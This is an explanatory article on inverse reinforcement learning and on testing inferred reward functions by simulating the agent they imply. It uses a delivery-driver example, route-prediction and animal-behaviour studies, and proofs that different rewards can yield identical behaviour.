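# Testing inferred preferences by simulating the agent they imply

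## From observed behaviour to a simulated agent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods that use a record of an agent's behaviour, such as taxi drivers' routes, shoppers' purchases, a mouse's paths through a maze or a computer program's outputs, to estimate what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores situations and actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL instead estimates the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem under this name in 2000. Economists had by then been studying a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, for more than a decade.

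Once an observer has estimated an agent's reward function from its behaviour, a reinforcement learning algorithm can use that estimate to produce a simulated agent with the inferred preferences. The original agent, whose behaviour supplied the data, may be a person, an animal or a program. Comparing the behaviour of the two agents is an obvious check on the inference. Researchers disagree about how much this check proves, partly because they build the simulation in different ways.

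### A driver, a junction and a traffic jam

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the transition dynamics (the probability that each action leads to each next state), a reward function, and a discount factor between zero and one that sets the weight given to later rewards. In a small example, the agent is a delivery driver heading to a depot. One unit of reward represents ten minutes, so losing time reduces reward.

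| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Motorway | −1 | Depot (80%) or jam (20%) |
| Junction | Back road | −2 | Depot |
| Jam | Leave at next exit | −2 | Depot |
| Jam | Wait | −3 | Depot |

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose over many mornings this driver takes the motorway 66% of the time and, when stuck in a jam, leaves at the next exit 73% of the time. Those percentages are the driver's policy. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as junction, motorway, jam, next exit, depot. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards. This trip is short, so the discount factor is one and the return is −1 − 2 = −3.

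Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as a product of the chance of its starting state $s_0$ and, at every step, the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state:

$$p(\tau) = I(s_0) \times \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \times \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

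The trajectory through the jam has probability 0.66 × 0.20 × 0.73, so it happens on roughly one morning in ten. Two of those factors come from the driver's choices and the third from the traffic. An observer with a log of such mornings has every column of the table except the rewards, which IRL is used to estimate.

### Why not simply copy the policy?

The observer could skip the rewards and use behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the state-action pairs in the log. For the driver, this means counting how often each action was taken in each state. The method doesn't assume that the driver is pursuing anything.

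*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cloned policy makes small errors, drifts into states the expert never visited, and then makes worse errors because it has no examples from those states. It gives the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If the robot copies the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection but not what to do at an intersection the expert never reached. If it infers a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a new route. An inferred reward can also be transferred between agents with different bodies or abilities, for which the same actions would have different effects. In a changed environment, a cloned policy may not even be usable, since it may violate constraints that the old environment did not have, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement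 Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out.

Economists want rewards for a related reason, to predict how people would respond to conditions nobody has yet lived under. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do. A team that included Rust estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the market under other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust call this kind of simulation "crash testing" a policy. In machine learning, the largest published application they know of is Google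 Maps. Its researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and using it to recommend routes improved global route quality by 16–24%.

Many tasks arguably need less than this. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) argues that demonstrations alone cannot reveal the reward behind them, and that learning a good policy is easier. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), an observer can rank policies correctly without the exact reward as long as the transition dynamics and discount factor stay fixed, because any reward that solves a looser version of the estimation problem gives the same differences in value between policies. Exact recovery matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself, for example as a description of what the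 agent prefers.

### One formula, two explanations

An agent that always chose the action with the highest long-run value would take the motorway every morning. The driver takes it on two mornings in three. Some decision model has to connect a fixed reward to variable behaviour, and the most common one is the soft-optimal policy. With reward $r$, dynamics $p$, discount factor $\beta$ and a noise scale $\sigma$, it rests on the soft Bellman equation:

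$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$. The soft Bellman equation replaces the ordinary equation's maximum of $Q$ over actions with a smooth approximation. The policy approaches strict maximisation as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, and random choice as $\sigma$ grows.

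The driver's percentages come from this formula with $\sigma = 1$. In the jam, the exit is worth −2 and waiting −3, so the exit's share is $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+e^{-3})$, or 73%, and the soft value of the jam is −1.69. At the junction, the motorway is worth −1 + 0.2 × (−1.69) = −1.34 and the back road −2, so the driver takes the motorway 66% of the time. An observer can also work backwards from the percentages, because the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their $Q$ values. A 73:27 split in the jam therefore means that leaving is worth one unit more than waiting. The split determines only this difference, not the values themselves, which is one of several reasons why many rewards fit the same behaviour.

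Economists explain these choice probabilities by things the driver knows and the observer doesn't, such as a parcel to drop off along the back road that morning. If the value of each action includes a random shock that only the driver sees, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), then a driver who always picks the best action will appear to the observer to choose at random, with exactly the probabilities above. Rust extended this idea to sequential decisions in 1987, building on Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices.

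Machine-learning researchers derive the formula from an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Rawat and Rust describe the bonus as a direct preference for randomising, while Gleave and Toyer describe it as a device for modelling suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

From the jam onward, the driver's average reward is −2.27 and the soft value is −1.69. Both derivations explain the gap of 0.58, one as the entropy of a 73:27 split and the other as the average value of the hidden shocks attached to the actions the driver chooses. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves more generally that if the noise scales match and the shocks average zero, the same reward produces the same $Q$ values, policy and distribution of trajectories under both accounts. Neither a record of states and actions nor a simulation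 can therefore distinguish the two accounts.

But the choice of account matters a good deal for a claim about preferences. Suppose the driver takes the back road one morning. If hidden shocks explain it, the driver had a reason and got the best available option. If it was a mistake, the driver lost about six minutes. If the driver has a taste for randomness, the driver valued the variety itself. Rawat and Rust find the last account hard to motivate, since it is unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention that entropy could instead represent the cost of gathering information, but note that this interpretation covers only a single decision. All these accounts keep the exponential rule, which real agents may not follow.

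### Building and running the simulation

The procedure has six steps.

1. Estimate the transition dynamics, from logged transitions or from known rules such as those of a game. Economists usually assume rational expectations as well, meaning that the agent's beliefs about what follows each action match the actual frequencies.
2. Estimate the reward function. The researcher chooses a form for it, often a weighted sum of features such as travel time, distance and tolls, and looks for the weights that best explain the data.
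3. Derive a policy from the reward. In a small problem a computer can solve the soft Bellman equation exactly. In a large one, a reinforcement learning algorithm has to find an approximate policy by trial and error.
4. Draw starting states, either from those in the data or deliberately from elsewhere.
5. Roll the policy forward: sample an action, sample the next state from the dynamics, and repeat. Each run is a rollout.
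6. Compare the rollouts with the trajectories of the original agent.

A thousand simulated mornings with the correct reward would show about 660 motorway trips and 132 jams, with the driver leaving at the exit in 96 of those jams. If the observer has the rewards exactly right but believes that jams occur half the time, the simulated driver takes the motorway on only 54% of mornings. A match or mismatch with the observed behaviour is therefore evidence about the reward, dynamics and decision model together. Some newer methods don't explicitly estimate the dynamics, but Rawat and Rust point out that they still implicitly assume rational expectations.

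The comparison in the last step can be done in many ways. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a divergence between the two distributions over whole trajectories. It calls an IRL problem well specified when some reward in the chosen class has a soft-optimal policy that reproduces the expert's distribution exactly. Cruder comparisons measure how often the agents choose the same action, or compare average totals such as minutes on the road.

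Those averages need careful interpretation, because fitting already involves simulation. The algorithm Gleave and Toyer describe guesses the reward weights, solves for the soft-optimal policy, and rolls it forward to find its average feature totals. It then adjusts the weights in proportion to the gap between those totals and the original agent's, and repeats the process until the gap closes. If the features are minutes and tolls, the simulated agent will therefore match the original on average minutes and tolls. Fresh evidence has to come from quantities or data not used in the fit.

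### Three policies that pass for the simulated agent

Papers that report a successful imitation do not always mean the same thing by it, because three different policies can produce the rollouts.

One kind of simulated agent is a policy copied from observed behaviour by behavioural cloning. It may match the original agent closely, but it is built without a reward, so the match is not evidence about any reward.

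Another candidate for the simulated agent is the policy trained alongside the reward. Most large-scale methods alternate between improving the reward estimate and improving a policy, and return both at the end. Good behaviour from this policy does not prove that the final reward is good, because the policy learned from every earlier version of the reward, and each version only had to correct what the policy was doing wrong at the time. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* makes the same distinction for methods whose rewards serve to tell the current policy from the demonstrator's, which is a different purpose from explaining the demonstrations.

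The remaining option is to freeze the finished reward, discard the policy trained alongside it, and train a new policy from a random start. Information about the original agent's choices can then reach the new policy only through the reward, so this is the only version of the exercise that tests the reward by itself. A failure may still come from the new training run, however.

In the driver example, co-trained and fresh policies are the same, because each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy and a computer can find it. With approximate training, they can differ greatly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, measured the difference in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour, labelled using a known true reward. The more they trained the co-trained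 policy, the better it ran, and the worse fresh policies did when trained on the resulting reward. They suggest that a skilled co-trained policy fills the data with good running, so the reward is learned from little data on the clumsy movements with which every fresh policy begins. They conclude that a method that passes only the co-trained test has learned a policy, and that calling its by-product a reward function is inaccurate.

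Their data were comparisons, and demonstrations may behave differently; they cite one IRL method whose fresh policies did match the expert. Later results are also mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting faulty rewards, and the corrected rewards mostly still worked when policies were retrained from new random starts. Longer training improved the outcome in a simulated pandemic. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, training well beyond the original number of steps made the policy worse, and the paper recommends keeping to that number. That is sensible engineering, but a reward that works only for one length of training is unlikely to describe what anybody wants. *IR$^3$* (2026), which reconstructs the rewards behind language models, trained new policies on its reconstructions and recovered 96–99% of the original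 models' gains. These policies used the same base model and training settings as the originals, so they were fresh in a weaker sense than McKinney's runners.

### With and without a known reward

The measure of success depends on whether the true reward is known. In a benchmark, the researcher writes a reward function, generates behaviour or comparisons from it, hides it from the learning algorithm, and uses it at the end to score the simulated agent. The usual score is regret, the return, measured by the true reward, that the agent loses by following the inferred one. Outside benchmarks, a true reward is rarely available for comparison, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Kang's examples are typical: workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, and physicians picking treatments. The observer has only a log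 of decisions. Some projects cover both settings. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) starts with simulated worlds whose reward structure is known, then applies the same method to real mice.

A good result in one setting does not guarantee a good result in the other, because the two scores measure different things. For example, a simulated driver might always take the motorway and always leave a jam at the next exit. By the rewards in the table, this agent averages −1.40 per trip, while the original driver averages −1.64. Its regret is zero, which a benchmark would record as a perfect result, but it wrongly predicts what the original driver will do on a third of all mornings. Low regret shows that a reward is good for learning the task, not that it describes this particular agent. For real people and animals, the only way to test the description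 is to compare it with their behaviour.

The "rollout method" tests an inferred reward by training a fresh policy on that reward alone and comparing its trajectories with the original agent's. Suppose they match in every respect anyone has checked. On one view, the reward has passed the relevant test, because it reproduces the behaviour from which the preferences were inferred. Gleave and colleagues argue that a match does not establish what the agent prefers, because many reward functions would have induced the same rollouts and only a small subset of them agree with those preferences.

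## The case for testing an inferred reward by whether it reproduces behaviour

The importance of Gleave and colleagues' objection depends on what the inferred reward is for. A company that wants a robot to make deliveries as well as an experienced driver doesn't need to know exactly what the driver values, as long as the robot satisfies those values equally well. A psychologist who wants to explain the driver's choices needs more than equal performance, but can at least rule out any explanation that implies different choices. Both have reason to compare rollouts with real behaviour.

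### A guarantee that does not need the true reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that covers the company's case. They assume that the original agent's reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer can measure, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one. For the delivery driver, the features might be travel time and tolls. A policy's expected feature counts are the discounted totals that it accumulates on average:

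$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \beta^{t} \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected return is simply $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore earn the same return, however different they look. If the simulated agent's counts $\mu(\tilde\pi)$ lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original agent's counts $\mu_E$, then

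$$|w^* \cdot \mu_E - w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi)| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu_E - \mu(\tilde\pi)\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because a vector has length at most one if the absolute values of its entries sum to at most one. The derivation doesn't use the weights' specific values, so the bound holds for every permitted weighting.

Suppose the motorway in the delivery example charges a toll. The original driver takes it on 66% of mornings and averages 16.4 minutes per trip, which gives feature counts of 1.64 for time (in units of ten minutes) and 0.66 for tolls. A simulated driver who takes the motorway on 70% of mornings, and behaves identically in jams, has counts of 1.62 and 0.70. The two pairs are about 0.05 apart. If the original driver cares only about time, the two drivers' returns therefore differ by at most 0.05, or half a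 minute. The same bound applies if the original driver cares only about tolls, or about any permitted mixture of the two, even if the simulated driver was trained on a reward for wide roads that ignored both.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a matching policy by trying a series of rewards. It starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the original agent beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list, and looks for new weights under which the original agent beats every policy on the list. The search ends when no weights give the original agent a margin larger than $\epsilon$.

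The resulting agent may be a mixture, which picks one policy from the list at random before each run and follows it to the end. For the delivery driver, one policy might always take the motorway and leave any jam at the next exit, which is best for someone who cares only about time. Another might always take the back road, which is best for someone who cares only about tolls. Following the motorway policy on 66% of mornings and the back-road policy on the rest reproduces the original driver's tolls exactly and the average time to within half a minute. The mixture matches the driver closely, but it was not derived from any single reward. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching feature counts, not on recovering the true reward.

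The guarantee does have conditions. The features must cover what the agent cares about. If part of the reward lies outside them, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest amount they miss in any state. The observer also needs enough data to estimate the original agent's counts. With $k$ features and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, the proof asks for

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\beta))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

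trajectories. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 175,000. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, and smaller samples may do well in practice. Finally, the guarantee applies to the environment in which the counts match, and a new road network would need a new argument.

### The match that fitting builds in

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single policy instead of a mixture. Many policies share the same feature counts, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond those needed to match the counts. When every action has a certain outcome, this choice gives each trajectory $\zeta$ a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward:

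$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ holds the feature totals along the trajectory, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To fit the weights, the observer maximises the average log probability of the observed trajectories, which is $\theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$, where $\tilde f$ is the observed average of the feature totals. The slope of this function is

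$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

which is the observed average minus the simulated average. At the best fit the slope is zero and the averages agree, so matching them again is no test of the reward. A mismatch would mean only that the fitting stopped too early, or that a penalty on large weights held it back.

A second delivery driver takes the motorway on 60% of mornings and never waits in a jam, but has the same average trip time as the first, 16.4 minutes. If travel time is the only feature, fitting a soft-optimal policy yields the same reward for both drivers. The fit guarantees that the simulated driver matches the second driver's average time, but the simulated driver waits in 27% of jams, an error that comparing only the averages would miss.

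With more features, the fitting procedure itself guarantees more of the match between simulated and observed behaviour. For example, if each road has its own weight, an unpenalised maximum-entropy fit will reproduce the observed traffic on every road in the training data.

### Rejecting models that generate the wrong behaviour

Cognitive scientists, notably Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin in 2017 and Wilson and Collins in 2019, have made a more general argument for simulation. Researchers often choose between models by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. This score compares only the models that somebody has thought of, so the best of them may still be unable to produce the effect that the experiment was designed to explain. Simulating the model reveals this failure, which makes it wrong as an explanation of that effect, however much better it scored than the others.

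Under this argument, failure is more informative than success. Other models, including models with different rewards, might also produce the right pattern, but a model that cannot produce it needs to change. In IRL, the part that needs changing may not be the reward.

How strict the test is depends on what the researcher compares. Held-out likelihood is the probability the model assigns to choices that were not used to fit it. Visit frequencies record how often each agent reaches each state, such as the jam, but ignore the order of events. Feature counts are even less detailed, since different sets of visits can add up to the same totals. Researchers can also compare patterns relevant to their question, such as how quickly people learn or how their choices change after a loss.

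Likelihood is an easier test than free-running simulation because it usually involves predicting one step at a time, with the model given the original agent's real history before each prediction. If the model wrongly predicts a left turn, it still starts its next prediction from the correct road. In a free-running simulation, it has to continue from its own mistake. A model that predicts each turn correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 20 turns of a route right only 36% of the time. The regret of behavioural cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task, as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) notes. In a longer task, the model has more chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can affect more of the steps that follow.

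A model's predictions can also be accurate largely because it is given the agent's real history. For example, if a gambler stays with one slot machine and switches about once every 20 plays, the rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 95% of the gambler's plays. But when the rule is simulated using its own past choices, it never switches.

Free-running simulations should be compared with the original agent by frequencies or patterns over many runs, though, because if the agent's choices vary, even a perfect simulation will often do something different on a given occasion. A perfect simulation of the first delivery driver would choose the same road as the driver on about 55% of mornings, because each independently takes the motorway two-thirds of the time. For real agents, nobody knows how much of the variation is unpredictable, so it is hard to say what score a perfect model would get.

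### Predicting the routes of real drivers

Route choice suits these tests because the road network is known and trips are plentiful. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described roads by type, speed and number of lanes, and junctions by the kind of turn, which gave 22 features. They fitted one set of weights to all the drivers, using 20% of the usable trips, and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The models predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

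| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

These are predictions of unseen trips, and maximum-entropy IRL did best. However, assuming that taxi drivers take the fastest route accounts for 72% of the distance, so the inferred preferences add only about six percentage points. The preferences were inferred from 25 drivers pooled together and may not describe any one of them.

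The narrow gap between the last two rows shows that an assumption about how drivers choose affects the estimate of what they want. Both methods predict the route that scores best under their fitted weights, but the weights differ because the methods assume different rules of choice. The turn-by-turn model assumes that a driver at each junction compares the best route available after each turn. If three routes are equally good and two share their first road, it gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

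A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), tested short and long predictions on the taxi data: the decision at the next intersection, the whole route to a known destination, and the destination given only part of the route.

Barnes and colleagues tested IRL on a far larger scale. They took two weeks of trips from Google Maps, used some dates for fitting and others for evaluation, and counted a prediction as correct only if the entire route matched. Their worldwide model predicted 49.6% of driving routes correctly. Choosing the fastest route got 38.9% right, and a baseline that added hand-tuned penalties for U-turns, unpaved roads and the like got 42.8%. The reported improvement of about 16% for driving is relative to the hand-tuned baseline. The 24% improvement is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which Google had no worldwide data. Many of the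 incorrect driving predictions differed only slightly from the real routes. On average, 72% of the road segments that appeared in either the predicted or the real route appeared in both.

Some parts of this reward improve prediction without representing preferences. The model has a separate parameter for each road segment, and some of these parameters compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is always open. The fitted reward corrected for this with a large bonus on the gated segment. The bonus helps predict where people drive, but it isn't evidence that they like the gate. The trips also came from people who had Google's navigation switched on, so some of the agreement may reflect drivers following directions.

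The results are also weak evidence about how people choose. In nine test cities, three IRL methods with the same form of reward but different decision models got 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of driving routes right. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the most accurate one may resemble human planning, because it weighs many possible paths over the next few steps and uses an approximation that takes less computation beyond them, but its lead was only 0.2 percentage points.

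In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of this field, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) sensibly distinguish predicting behaviour from recovering preferences. Held-out trips measure how well a model predicts behaviour for the population, road network and actions that the data represent. To show that a method has recovered preferences, they argue, researchers need interventions or data generated from known parameters. Even a change of city can affect accuracy. When Barnes and colleagues used rewards fitted in one of five cities to predict routes in another, accuracy ranged from slightly better to 9% worse.

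### Simulated gamblers and simulated mice

Psychologists often use a posterior predictive check. A Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set. The researcher draws values from this range, simulates the experiment with each draw, and checks whether the real data look like a typical simulated data set.

*Learning environment-specific learning rates* (Simoens, Verguts and Braem, 2024) reports such a check on 216 people who chose between slot machines in two virtual casinos. In one casino the better machine stayed the same throughout a block of trials, and in the other it changed every 16 to 24 trials. The best-fitting model gave each person separate learning rates for the two casinos and for wins and losses. Simoens and colleagues simulated 12,000 sequences of choices per person, averaged the simulated rewards, and compared them with the rewards each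 person had won. The correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across the three experiments.

These correlations are high, but the test is fairly lenient. They show that the model can be used to distinguish successful gamblers from unsuccessful ones, but they would be just as high if every simulated person won 5% less often than the real one. Total winnings are also a poor measure of how soon people switch after the better machine changes, which is the behaviour that a learning rate is supposed to explain. In a separate exercise, the researchers generated ten data sets from each of six models, and their procedure identified the correct model in 59 cases out of 60. The procedure can evidently distinguish these six models, but people may use a process that none of them describes.

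Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025), in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, checked their model against patterns closer to the claim they wanted to test. Their participants watched a partner choose among three options and then made their own choices. The model combines imitation of the partner's actions with learning from the partner's rewards. Its simulations reproduced both the overall learning curve and the separate effects of the partner's past actions and past rewards on participants' next choices. A model without imitation might still produce a plausible learning curve, but it would have trouble reproducing the effect of the partner's actions.

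Both studies assumed that participants were trying to win rewards and estimated how they learned to do so, rather than inferring what they wanted. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* (Bruijns, Lau and colleagues, 2025) goes further and models behaviour without a goal or reward function. It studies 134 mice as they learned to turn a wheel according to which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. The model describes a mouse as moving between hidden states, with as many states as the data require. Each state sets the probability of a left or right response, given the pattern's contrast and the mouse's recent choices.

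To simulate a session, Bruijns and colleagues gave the model the real sequence of patterns and the mouse's initial state. The model then sampled the length of each state, the state that followed and every choice. Its tendency to repeat past choices was based on its own simulated choices, not the mouse's. They ran more than 1,200 simulations for each mouse. The simulations were generally close to the real behaviour, with a modest tendency to overestimate accuracy.

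That error arose because mice often perform worse towards the end of a session, and the simulation sometimes failed to enter a state of poor performance at the right time. One-step prediction could hide this failure, because a run of real mistakes would help to reveal that the mouse had entered such a state. The simulations also exposed a fault in the coding of contrast. The model treated patterns of 50% and 100% contrast as almost the same, but some mice responded to them quite differently. When the researchers changed the coding and refitted a sample of 84 mice, most of the discrepancy disappeared. Held-out likelihood was less discriminating. A version with only one hidden state predicted held-out trials surprisingly well, even though it left out the switching that the model was designed to capture.

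The mouse simulations show that a model with no objective can also generate realistic behaviour over whole sessions, so a good match alone is not strong evidence of an inferred objective. A reward-based model supports a claim about preferences only if it does something a purely descriptive model does not, such as explaining the same behaviour with far fewer parameters or predicting what the agent will do in a new situation.

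### A driver model that crashes

The clearest example of what simulation can catch is a failed model of human drivers. Some designs for self-driving cars use such models to predict how drivers will respond to the car. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt one and tested it on drone recordings of German motorways. The model's reward function has four features, which concern keeping a preferred speed, staying near the centre of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles.

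Siebinga and colleagues took 5,581 recordings of drivers moving one lane to the left and tried to fit a separate set of weights to each. The fit failed in 2,302 cases, mostly, it seems, because the procedure moved toward weights that rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. The researchers set the other 3,279 simulated drivers about as easy a test as they could, putting each one back into the scene that had supplied its weights and giving it perfect knowledge of how the surrounding vehicles would move.

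| Outcome | Human drivers | Simulated drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 100% | 40.2% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 0% | 18.1% |
| Hit another vehicle | 0% | 26.7% |
| Left the road | 0% | 15.0% |

Even the simulated drivers that changed lanes did so less cautiously than people. They were on average 0.85 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when they changed lanes, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans.

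Maximum-entropy IRL automatically matches the feature counts in its training data only when fitting and simulation use the same decision model. Here the fitting method allowed for imperfect human choices, while the simulated drivers maximised their reward exactly and looked only a fifth of a second ahead. The procedure therefore didn't guarantee that the simulated drivers would behave like the human ones, which is why the reward could fail so badly on its own training data.

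The features also caused trouble. The penalty for being close to other vehicles covered a zone of fixed shape around each one. A person who moves into a gap in a busy left lane enters such a zone, and the fit could account for this only by giving collisions a low weight. The simulated driver still had nothing to gain by moving towards the vehicles on the left, so it stayed in its lane. With so little weight on collisions, it then ran into the vehicle ahead. Taken as preferences, the weights would imply that people who had just changed lanes safely hardly minded crashing.

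A single error score could have hidden all this. A simulated car that clips its neighbour may be only slightly to one side of the path the human took, so its average error will be small. Siebinga and colleagues therefore recommend first checking whether the model performs the right manoeuvre, and only then measuring how closely its timing and safety margins match people's.

They used only one lane change to fit each simulated driver, but they doubt that more data would have helped much, because better weights cannot make up for unsuitable features. Their results count against this particular combination of features, planning horizon and decision rule, and other IRL models of driving may do better. But the fitting procedure converged on a set of weights for every simulated driver that crashed, so convergence did not indicate which drivers would crash.

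## Why different rewards can produce identical simulations

Although a driver model that crashes must be wrong somewhere, a model whose simulations match the original agent in every respect isn't necessarily right. An observer who knows an agent's policy can always write down a reward that reproduces it exactly, without learning anything about what the agent wants.

### A reward copied from the policy

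The recipe is to take the probability with which the original agent chooses each action and use its logarithm as the reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise scale. A soft-optimal agent with this log-policy reward behaves exactly like the original. To prove it, guess that every state has a value of zero under $\hat r$. The simulated agent then has nothing to gain or lose in later states, so $\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a)$. The soft Bellman equation gives the value of each state as

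$$\hat V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\{\log \pi(a \mid s)\} = \sigma \log 1 = 0$$

which agrees with the guess. The equation has only one solution, so the guess is correct. The simulated agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp\{\hat Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$, and this is simply $\pi(a \mid s)$. The argument, which appears in van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, requires only that the original agent takes every action with some positive probability.

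For the delivery driver, the log-policy rewards are −0.42 for the motorway, −1.08 for the back road, −0.31 for leaving a jam and −1.31 for waiting in it. A simulated driver with these rewards takes the motorway on 66% of mornings and leaves 73% of jams, just like the real one. But the rewards misrepresent the real driver's preferences. They make every state worth zero, so the simulated driver is as happy to be stuck in a jam as to have arrived at the depot. If jams became common enough to affect half of all motorway trips, the real driver would take the motorway on only 54% of mornings, while the simulated driver would still take it on 66%.

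Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator". It passes even the strict version of the rollout method, because a freshly trained policy converges on the same probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that searching for the best reward among log-policy rewards is the same problem as fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. An IRL method with a very flexible reward, such as a large neural network, may therefore do little more than cloning. Its simulations could be excellent, but they would be no better evidence of a preference than a cloned policy's.

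### All the rewards that fit

The log-policy reward is one member of a large family. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, known as a potential, and add its expected discounted change to the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it leaves optimal policies unchanged, and Kang gives the proof for soft-optimal ones. Suppose that shaping lowers the value of every state by $\Phi(s)$. Then

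$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\{V(s') - \Phi(s')\} = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount of value, so the state's value falls by that amount, as assumed. The differences in value between actions stay the same, so the choice probabilities, which depend only on those differences, don't change.

Two rewards give the same policy only if one is a shaped version of the other. Magnac and Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it for agents with an entropy bonus in 2021. For finite problems, the proof starts from the fact that any soft-optimal agent satisfies $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same policy, then $Q_1 - V_1 = Q_2 - V_2$. With $\Phi = V_1 - V_2$, this becomes $Q_2 = Q_1 - \Phi$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next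 state from each side shows that $r_2$ is $r_1$ shaped by $\Phi$. Setting $\Phi = V_1$ gives the log-policy reward.

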